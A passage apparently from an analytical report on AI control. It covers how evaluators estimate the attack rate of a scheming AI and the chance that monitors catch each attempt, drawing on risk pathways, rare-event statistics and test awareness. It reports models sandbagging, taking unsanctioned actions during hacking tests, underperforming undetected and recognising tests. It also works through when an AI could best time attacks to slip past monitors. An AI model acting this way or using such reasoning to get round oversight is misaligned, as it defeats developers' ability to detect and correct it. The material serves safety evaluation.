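| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate |
| Code backdoors to help future models | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Low | Low | Weak |
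| Copying itself out and operating alone | Low | High | Strong |
| Persistent unauthorised deployment inside the company | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Moderate |

The ratings are given only in words. If "low" meant one to three successes, "moderate" ten and "high" fifty, an attacker facing d = 0.2 would have a 51% to 80% chance of succeeding on the low-frequency pathways, 11% on the moderate ones and almost none on the rest.

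But d differs between pathways too. Diffuse sandbagging needs the most successes, yet Anthropic drew little reassurance from monitoring there, because each piece of poor work can pass for an honest failure. When d is small, (1 − d)^h is close to e^(−hd), so the AI's chance of escaping detection depends mainly on the product of h and d. If the safeguards recognise one act of sandbagging in 1,000, an AI has a 95% chance of getting away with 50 of them and a 37% chance of getting away with 1,000. Needing many successes therefore protects the developer only if reviewers have some real chance of recognising each one.

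Leaks need few actions and little skill. They were also the pathway Anthropic was least able to rule out, although it thought they were the furthest removed from direct catastrophe. Anthropic had run a small test in which Opus 4 found documents exposing severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It ran 11 scenarios ten times each, and the model never leaked the documents. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods were far from ruling out a rare behaviour that can occur within a single transcript. The next edition, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight pathways, with no separate one for leaks.

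### Why one-off actions were harder to rule out

The pilot rested on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across interactions. Together these claims make a long secret campaign implausible, but they give much less reason to rule out a single harmful act. Anthropic therefore concluded that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that need extended, reliable execution and less about harms from one-off actions. It acknowledged that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

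One part of the pilot's argument is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The pilot rated targeted sabotage of safety research as low frequency, and Anthropic thought that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough to prevent catastrophe, because people could reverse most of the harm if they found it reasonably quickly. If the safeguards catch 5% of attempts, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 attempts, but only a 14% chance of catching at least one of three. A low catch probability is enough when the AI has to try many times, and the low-frequency rating implies that it might not have to.

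The first of the three claims has also quickly become outdated. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In April, it extended this description to tasks of hours or days for Mythos Preview. A pathway that was safe in 2025 because it required sustained, complex work now needs a different defence.

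### METR's reviews and the change of rating in August 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. Bowman wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR disagreed on some details but agreed that the risk was very low. A separate team inside Anthropic criticised some of the framing but reached the same conclusion.

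The next review was more critical. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which the model might have recognised as tests. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

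Those weeks are good evidence against a reckless AI, which would probably have done something visible by then, but much weaker evidence against a patient one.

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave high-stakes sabotage the same rating of very low but not negligible. The August edition raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. According to the wording thezvi relays, the individual claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased.

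The August risk model also sorts misalignment by how easily developers would notice it. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rates mitigation of catastrophic harm as likely if the harm comes from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only somewhat likely if it comes from unnoticed pervasive misalignment. thezvi thinks even "somewhat likely" is too generous, since an AI that had hidden a pervasive problem from its developer would probably get past the developer's safeguards as well.

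The August report makes separate claims for reversible and irreversible threats. For reversible threats, it argues that a model will try several times and get caught at least once. For irreversible threats, Anthropic focuses on an AI that copies its weights out of the company and on one that keeps an unauthorised copy running inside it, and argues that staff would probably detect and contain both. thezvi is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. One successful escape might be enough, so predicting that the AI would try again provides little reassurance.

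thezvi also reads the repeated-attempts argument as relying on the AI's planning. To succeed even once, the AI would have to think about the plan a good deal, and monitors would see some of that thinking. This could help a lot against a single act. If planning takes ten monitored steps and each has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, the chance of one undetected success falls from 80% to 48%. The benefit disappears if the AI can plan without writing its reasoning down, and one of METR's recommendations in March was to investigate hidden misaligned reasoning more deeply.

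Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the August report. They could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning but not the internal evidence behind it.

### A fixed number of documents

Data poisoning shows how much the unit used to measure h matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times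 as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

A limit on the share of documents an attacker can poison becomes useless as the dataset grows, unlike a limit on the number. Suppose a developer accepts contamination of up to 0.01%. In a dataset of a million documents, this allows 100 poisoned ones, fewer than the 250 that worked in the study. In a dataset of a billion, it allows 100,000. Larger datasets would be safer if an attacker needed to control some share of the data, as many people had assumed.

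A fixed number of poisoned documents is also easier to hide in a larger dataset. If a filter flags 1% of clean documents and half of poisoned ones, 250 poisoned documents raise the total number of flags by two standard deviations in a dataset of about 380,000. In a much larger dataset, the total would look normal.

The choice of unit can greatly change the estimated risk. An AI that writes training data in batches might produce all 250 documents in a single job, so h is 250 if evaluators count documents and 1 if they count jobs. If a filter has an independent 2% chance of catching each document, all 250 get through 0.6% of the time. If the documents are so alike that the filter catches either all of them or none, they all get through 98% of the time.

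In the pilot, Anthropic was partly reassured by its belief that poisoning a successor would require much more data than a single transcript could produce. The 2025 result weakens that belief but does not refute it, because producing gibberish on cue is much simpler than acquiring a new goal, which the pathway requires. The models in the study were also far smaller than those developers now deploy.

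### Few good opportunities

One of four recurring limits on a scheming AI's attempts is that good opportunities are scarce. Most of the coding agent's 200,000 actions involve routine edits to unimportant files, so even an AI that wanted to do serious harm might get only a handful of chances.

This limit was more reasonable to assume when models had less access. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions in its risk pathways, and that the company couldn't rule out any pathway based on limited access alone.

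Scarce opportunities are a more plausible assumption for an AI that becomes misaligned only in certain contexts. Anthropic's main worry was that a context that triggers harmful behaviour might also be a good opportunity, which it expected to be rare but possible. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a good opportunity for the coding agent, and one context in 1,000 triggers harmful behaviour. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 0.2 times on average in 200,000 actions. With 1,000 copies of the agent, each taking 200,000 actions, they coincide 200 times on average. Scarcity therefore limits how often this happens per action, but the total still grows with use.

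Whether an AI schemes may also depend on how good its opportunity is. thezvi points out that an AI could be triggered to scheme when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it realises it has a lot to gain. A single copy would then act on all 200 of its good opportunities, instead of 0.2 of them on average. So evaluators can reasonably assume few opportunities when they can list them, for example because only a few of an agent's tasks involve access to model weights. A general sense that most work is harmless doesn't justify a small k.

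### Fear of being caught

An AI that expected operators to shut it down or retrain it if they caught it would have a reason to limit its attempts. This is probably the best argument for assuming a small budget, but it also implies that the AI would choose carefully when to act.

Suppose the AI makes an attempt only when it correctly expects the catch probability to be below 5%. The chance that five attempts all escape detection is then more than 77%, compared with 33% at the average catch probability of 20%. An evaluator who assumes that fear of being caught limits the AI to five attempts (k = 5), but still uses the average catch probability d, accounts for caution reducing the number of attempts but not for it making each attempt less likely to be caught.

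The threat of being caught can also deter an AI less as the end of its deployment approaches. Suppose a successful attempt is worth as much to the AI as two more weeks of operation, and being caught means losing all the weeks it has left. With d = 0.2, an attempt gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 weeks on average and loses 0.2 weeks for each week remaining. The AI would therefore hold back until it had fewer than eight weeks left. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so an AI that expected to be replaced might become more dangerous towards the end of its deployment, after a long clean record had led people to relax.

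Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 raised the possibility that a misaligned model might decide that the risk of being caught was too great, and either do nothing or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months after public release. The absence of bad behaviour would then not be good evidence of alignment. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, because it expected that less careful models would have tried and failed first, which would have served as a warning. In April, Anthropic repeated the argument for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, and gave less weight to experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was such a large step up.

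Some misaligned behaviour may involve no fear of detection. Anthropic has seen its models take unwanted actions to get around obstacles to a task, and an AI that regards an action as part of its job has no reason to hide it. Fear of detection is therefore a reason to assume a small budget for a careful schemer, but not a steady low rate or random timing, and we can infer little from it about an AI that doesn't realise operators would object.

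### Copies that can't coordinate

A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, and most of them can't see what the others are doing, so a plan that needs several copies to play different parts should be hard to carry out. If each copy decides at random whether to act, the copies will sometimes make more attempts in total than any of them intended, which gives the monitor more chances to catch one.

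These difficulties don't limit harms that add up when many copies react the same way to the same cue. Many agents also now work in teams, where they can see and imitate each other.

If agents imitated each other, their attempts would no longer be independent. Suppose two other agents see each harmful attempt and each copies it with probability 0.4. Each attempt then leads to 0.8 more on average, and a chain started by one attempt averages five in total. If three agents see each attempt, it leads to 1.2 more on average, and the chain can spread until few agents are left to join it.

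A shared budget of five attempts would be a poor assumption for agents that imitate each other like this. Catching one agent and discarding its work might leave its teammates just as likely to try the same thing, so operators would also need to check the agents that saw the attempt.

It is reasonable to assume that copies working separately can't divide up a complicated plan, but they could still all do the same simple thing.

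### Difficulty holding to a low rate

An AI that tries to act only rarely must avoid both acting too often and never acting at all. In 2025, Anthropic found Opus 4 extremely poor at this in the test conditions that most resembled real deployment with intermittent monitoring. A schemer with this weakness would probably give itself away by acting repeatedly. But in March 2026, researchers reported that frontier models can act at low target rates, so evaluators can no longer safely assume that the most capable models are unable to do this.

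Even a model with perfect control over its rate would still face some of this difficulty, because random choices don't produce an exact total. Suppose a harm needs five attempts, and many separate copies each decide at random whether to make one. If they aim for an average of five, they will make fewer than five 44% of the time. To have a 95% chance of making at least five, they need to average about nine. With d = 0.2, this raises the chance that the safeguards catch at least one attempt to 84%, from 67% for exactly five attempts.

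Copies that can't keep a shared count of their attempts are at a modest disadvantage compared with a single agent that has a record of its own work and so can stop after the fifth attempt.

### Assuming the worst rate

None of these limits gives evaluators a number they can use for every harm, and there are three main views about what to do instead. One is to assume whatever rate is worst for the defender, as the cryptographers do. A scheming AI would choose its own rate and might know a lot about the monitor, so any lower assumption is a guess about its psychology. Such guesses go out of date quickly, as the pilot's claims about Opus 4 did. Assuming too few attempts is also a much worse error than assuming too many, because it could leave a developer unprepared for an irreversible harm, whereas assuming too many wastes reviewers' time.

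If attempts are independent and the AI is stopped the first time it is caught, its chance of h successes is the same for every budget of at least h attempts. For a harm that needs one success, the chance is 80% whether the AI has a budget of one attempt or a thousand. Evaluators could publish this chance for several values of h without having to settle the budget, k.

The reply is that assuming the worst rate means little without also assuming the worst catch probability. If the AI can find a type of attack that the safeguards catch only 1% of the time, its chance of 50 successes is 61%, not one in 70,000. An evaluator who combines the worst rate with an average catch probability may wrongly believe that the estimate is cautious. But if the evaluator assumes that the safeguards catch nothing, every monitor fails, and the evaluator can't choose between them.

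The attack rate that is worst for the defender also differs between safeguards. Against a test that only counts flags, an agent did best with about ten attacks a week, and made about 110 before detection. If reviewers also catch each attack with a probability of 0.2, the same agent averages only about four successes. Adding together the worst result for each safeguard would describe an attacker that couldn't exist, so evaluators need to look for the rate that is worst when all the safeguards work together.

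### Estimating the rate from observed behaviour

Others would start from what AI systems have done. Developers have records of hundreds of millions of runs, far more evidence than arms inspectors had about a country's intentions. Risk managers in medicine and aviation rely on incident rates, and if an estimate based on incidents is wrong, people can see the error and correct it. Models also tend to change gradually. If a future model were going to hide harmful actions well, earlier models should have tried it and done it badly. On this view, nobody has to assume the worst about a system when related models have a long, mostly clean record.

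The observed rates vary enormously, though. In summer 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed the model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a different test, by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). This rate is about 10,000 times the first. The two counts use somewhat different definitions, but most of the gap must come from differences in the models, tasks and settings.

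The choice of denominator matters almost as much. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents as severe. The rate is one in 120 million if every transcript counts, or one in 2.3 million if only the 9.2 million do. In many of the excluded transcripts, the model may have had no opportunity to break into anything.

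The missed incident happened in January and came to light in August. thezvi notes that Anthropic found the earlier incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. If a developer can overlook a break-in that a model made no special effort to hide, the developer's estimate for hidden attacks could be much too low.

These incidents are also weak evidence about scheming. In all four, the model was doing the hacking task that the evaluators had set. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A scheming AI would behave differently depending on whether it expected people to look, so a rate from observed runs may not apply to unobserved ones. Observed rates are a sensible starting point for estimating careless or overeager behaviour, but for scheming they give a lower bound at best. How far above that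 bound the estimate should go depends on what can be inferred from tests about attacks too rare to appear in them.

### Planning for one decisive act

A third view is that developers should worry mainly about a single act that people can't undo, such as an AI copying its weights to an outside computer. Scarce opportunities and fear of being caught both give a careful AI reason to make few attempts and save them for acts that matter most. Monitoring is also weakest against single acts, since a catch probability that almost rules out a 50-step harm still misses a single act 80% of the time. If one attempt is enough, the rate of attempts matters little. Developers would do better to identify the few actions that could be decisive and make each one very hard to complete. If they could raise d to 0.99 for those actions alone, they would reduce the chance of missing one from 80% to 1% without reading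 any more of the AI's routine work.

However, a decisive act usually takes several steps. Anthropic rated an AI's escape as requiring few but very complex misaligned actions. If copying the weights takes five steps and each has an independent 20% chance of detection, the AI finishes undetected 33% of the time. A developer that planned as if there were only one step would overstate the danger and might neglect the early steps, where it could still intervene easily.

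Focusing only on decisive acts also leaves slow harms unaddressed. Guarding the model's weights, for example, doesn't stop an AI from underperforming on safety research for years, and an AI that found the decisive acts well guarded might do that instead.

Small acts can also prepare for a large one. Anthropic gives the example of a model that subtly misreports research results until people trust a safeguard too much, and then exploits that safeguard. Each misreported result might look like an ordinary error, and none would be on a list of decisive actions. By the time the AI tried something irreversible, the 99% catch probability its developer was counting on might rest on results the AI had helped produce.

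## What can a test say about attacks too rare to appear in it?

If the coding agent attacks once in 40,000 actions, a test of 3,000 actions will contain no attack 93% of the time. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that an AI never attacks, but it limits how often the AI could be attacking. Evaluators can tighten that limit with methods that use more than a count of attacks. All these methods rely on the AI behaving in the test as it would in real use, and a scheming AI has a reason to behave differently in the test.

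### The rule of three

Suppose an AI attacks with probability p in each of m independent trials. The chance that none of the trials contains an attack is (1 − p)^m. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate after m clean trials is about 3/m. If the rate is p, the chance that all m trials are clean is (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−pm) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/m, and lower when p is higher.

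| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Attacks in ten million actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number of attacks may well be zero, but 3,000 trials without an attack can't rule out a rate of one per 1,000 actions. At that rate, there would be 10,000 attacks in ten million actions. The coding agent would make 200 attacks over its 200,000 actions, which is forty times its assumed budget of five.

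OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. The model redid the last turn of each task in a simulation, and a monitor graded the results for severity. The top grade is for actions that seem to belong to a broader misaligned plan, which is close to scheming. No task received it. By the rule of three, the rate of such actions could still be as high as one in 18,000, or about 550 in ten million tasks, even if the monitor detects every one. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles.

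The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic's leak test of Opus 4 had 110 clean runs, ten in each of 11 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on the leak rate is 2.7%. But if the scenario determines whether the model leaks, repeating it adds no information. The test then has only 11 independent trials, and up to 24% of similar scenarios could produce a leak.

### Forecasting from near misses

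The rule of three counts a trial in which the AI nearly attacked the same as one in which it never would have. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) started a line of work that uses the difference between such trials. Language models generate text partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces a behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimated it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would give one specified harmful answer.

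Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. As the number of queries grows, so does the highest probability among them, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how fast. Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

−ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation and extended it to the size of the deployment.

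For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could predict this from 1,000 queries, even if it had sampled one answer to each and seen nothing wrong.

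Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

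The new method underestimated the true probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is. The new method's average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so its forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

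Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts on misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions in which one answer had the model gain power, avoid being switched off, or copy its weights elsewhere. They asked these questions under up to 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the evaluation had made that answer the more likely one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written answers may not predict what it does with real tools.

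For a scheming AI, the larger difficulty is that there may be no near misses. Suppose the coding agent always attacks when it sees a particular cue, and only then, and the cue appears in one context in 40,000. If evaluators test 1,000 contexts, there is a 97.5% chance that every one has an elicitation probability of zero. Sampling each context a thousand times would then produce no attacks, so there would be no line to extend. The method suits behaviour that becomes gradually more likely as the situation changes, so it fits a model that sometimes gives in to a persuasive request better than one that waits for an opportunity.

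### Reaching rarer events

Later researchers have tried to estimate much smaller probabilities without billions of trials. One approach is to split a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-100,000 event becomes five stages that each have a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. At each stage, evaluators keep the cases that came closest to the event, generate variations on them, and measure what share come closer still. A few hundred samples per stage can replace millions of ordinary ones.

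*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of small language models. It estimated how often a model given random input would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word), for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched for inputs that produced the token often found none for the rarest tokens, so they estimated zero. Another earlier method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token.

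The best method depended on how much weight each kind of error received. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated performed best. An evaluator worried about irreversible harm might reasonably prefer that method.

Even checking such estimates is hard. The "true" probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion token turned up only about four times, so the standard error was nearly half the measured probability. The models had only one to four layers, and producing one token is far simpler than carrying out an attack.

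*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to full-sized models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. The researchers looked for prompts that made a model produce extremely long answers, and could estimate the probability of such a prompt with as few as 200 queries. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

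Splitting needs a measure of how close each case came to the rare event. If the event is a 10,000-word answer, length works as the measure, because a 5,000-word answer is closer to it than a 50-word one. It is much harder to tell whether an AI that did its job properly was close to attacking.

Another approach is to make the behaviour more common and then correct for the increase. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues, who altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted down each answer in proportion to how much more likely the alteration had made it, so an answer made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

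Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour is still hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to generate them. No earlier training method beat the baseline of sampling from the original model until enough examples turned up and then training on those. Because that baseline needs examples to train on, it doesn't help with an attack nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI has instead made its tests larger and more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Most forecasts for three GPT-5-series models fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would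 use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. It was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real environment closely enough.

The same work shows that a realistic audit can fall well short of the rule of three. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule gives an upper bound of roughly one in 230,000. Williams and colleagues claimed only that they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at least once in 35,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would reliably pick up a new kind only after ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They also point out that a catastrophic failure with a rate of one in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it would is about 10%.

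### When the AI can tell that it is in a test

All these estimates assume that the situations in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave cases where it fails to later work. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

Small differences between situations can change the attack rate a lot. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI includes the results in the system card. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer that tested with one set of rules and deployed with the other would get the rate wrong by a factor of 30, even if the model wasn't deceptive.

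Ordinary mismatches can push the estimate either way, and evaluators can reduce them by collecting more representative data. A scheming AI that suspects a test would push the estimate down every time. Suppose it attacks at rate r when it believes that its situation is real, and recognises a test with probability t. Its attack rate in the test is then r(1 − t), and the upper bound on r after m clean trials becomes

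3 / (m(1 − t)).

If the AI recognises 99% of tests, 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 30 unrecognised ones, and r could be as high as 10%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials puts an upper limit on r.

A value of t that high is realistic for conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and misclassified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A model that refrained from attacking whenever it suspected a test would therefore miss few real opportunities to attack. However, GPT-5.2 was prompted to look for tests and could see the whole transcript, and a model in the middle of a task might not make this judgment unprompted.

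Developers' reports suggest that models often suspect they are being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. In 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research found it in 41% to 51% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, depending on how long the model reasoned. These figures don't measure a trend because the tests were different, but Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models.

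Evaluators can discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may notice the test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 didn't always say when it was aware of being tested. Anthropic had earlier decided not to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it expected the model to have recognised the scenarios even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo likewise concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

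Simulated deployments are harder to recognise as tests because they start from real conversations. In the ChatGPT study, signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rate in real traffic. The gap was wider in OpenAI's simulation of coding work, where another model had to invent many of the results that Astra's commands would have produced. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

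A model that suspects it is being tested may be careless because it thinks nothing is at stake, and it will then look worse in the test than in use. In the hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its targets might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell whether Astra would have attacked real ones. This effect makes carelessness harder to estimate, but it doesn't help the test catch an AI that is trying to pass.

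### Measuring the rate and measuring the catch probability

In a propensity test, evaluators give a model ordinary work and an opportunity to do harm, and count how often it takes the opportunity unprompted. They can also run an instructed test, in which they tell the model to do harm without being noticed and count how often the safeguards catch it.

Only a propensity test estimates the attack rate r. An instructed test can't, because a model that attacks whenever someone tells it to might never attack otherwise. However, a propensity test fails if the model hides its inclination to attack. An instructed test avoids this problem because it measures the catch probability d, not the model's inclination. Astra's system card reports compatible results from both kinds of test. The UK institute found no unprompted sabotage of safety research, while OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade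 its monitors when told to.

Instructed tests also need far fewer trials. If the safeguards catch 40 of 200 attacks, d is about 0.2, give or take 0.06. Observing even ten attacks from an agent that attacks once in 40,000 actions would take about 400,000 trials.

The rule of three also applies when developers want to show that d is very high. To support a claim that the safeguards catch at least 99% of attempts to copy the model's weights, evaluators would need to see them catch about 300 attempts in a row. If those attempts were all variations on one method, they would provide little evidence about how well the safeguards catch a different method.

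An instructed test assumes that the model attacks as well as it can. A scheming AI might attack clumsily on purpose, so that its developer overestimates d and trusts the monitor too much. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could underperform in tests without being detected by monitors designed to notice underperformance. Evaluators can guard against this by also testing attacks from people and other models, and using the lowest catch probability for any attacker as their estimate of d. A model that attacks clumsily then can't raise the estimate, but evaluators still won't have seen its best attacks.

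Evaluators who have a value for d, the chance of catching each attempt, can also learn from a deployment with no catches, where the situations are certain to be real. If d is 0.2 and attempts are caught independently, 14 attempts would all escape only 4% of the time. Evaluators can therefore rule out 14 or more attempts with at least 95% confidence, however many actions the AI took. If the AI attacks only where d is 0.05, they can rule out only 59 or more.

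## How do evaluation results change when the assumed budget is wrong?

Evaluators can measure a monitor's catch probability accurately and still misjudge the risk if they are wrong about how the attacker behaves. In *Games for AI Control*, Griffin, Thomson and colleagues found that safety and usefulness scores depend on modelling assumptions such as the audit budget and the auditors' error rate.

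The examples below use invented numbers. Each keeps the monitor fixed and changes one assumption to show how much the estimate rises or falls.

### Too many attempts, or too few

Suppose the safeguards catch each attempt with probability 0.05. An evaluator who expects 100 attempts will calculate a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. If the AI makes a single attempt, the chance is 5%.

Assuming more attempts than the AI will make also leads evaluators to overestimate damage. If operators stop the AI the first time they catch it, an AI with a budget of 100 attempts achieves 19 successes on average, and an AI that makes one attempt achieves 0.95. Overestimating damage errs on the side of caution, whereas overestimating the chance of detection makes the AI look safer than it is. For a harm that takes only one success, the budget again makes no difference.

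That last result holds only if a catch ends the AI's run. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the arithmetic for an outsider who can repeatedly try to get a harmful answer from a model. If each try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after one try, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. A monitored AI could do just as well if operators blocked the actions they caught but left it running, whereas its chance would stay at 1% however many attempts it had planned if they stopped it at the first catch. Evaluators therefore need to know what operators do after a catch to judge how much the budget matters.

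Assuming the wrong budget may do little harm to the choice of defence, even when it makes the predicted results badly wrong. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for choosing which security alerts to investigate. In their test on network intrusions, harmless traffic raised about 92,000 alerts every half hour, and the defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500. The defender planned for an attacker with 120 units of effort, but the real attacker had 60 or 180. The defender's losses were about 5% higher than if it had known the true budget. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the increase stayed below 10%, although a wrong estimate did more harm to a rival method.

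These results show that a policy based on the wrong budget can still be nearly right, but not that a defender could have predicted its losses from that budget. Similarly, an arms inspector's best schedule can be the same for every k while the expected number of violations varies ninefold. Tong and colleagues also tested only modest errors, such as an estimate of 120 when the truth is 180. An estimate of 100 when the truth is one is much further off.

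### Attacks that arrive together

Suppose reviewers can examine 100 actions from each batch of work. Each batch contains 10,000 harmless actions, of which 100 get a high suspicion score. Half of all attacks also score high. Reviewers pick at random among the high-scoring actions. If a batch contains one attack, they can examine almost every high-scoring action, so they catch the attack with a probability of about 0.5.

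If the same batch contains 1,000 attacks, about 500 of them score high, along with the 100 false alarms. Reviewers can read only one in six of these high-scoring actions, so the chance of catching each attack is 0.5 × 1/6, or about 0.08.

| Attacks in one batch | Chance of catching each | Caught on average | Uncaught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
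| 100 | 0.33 | 33 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 83 | 917 |

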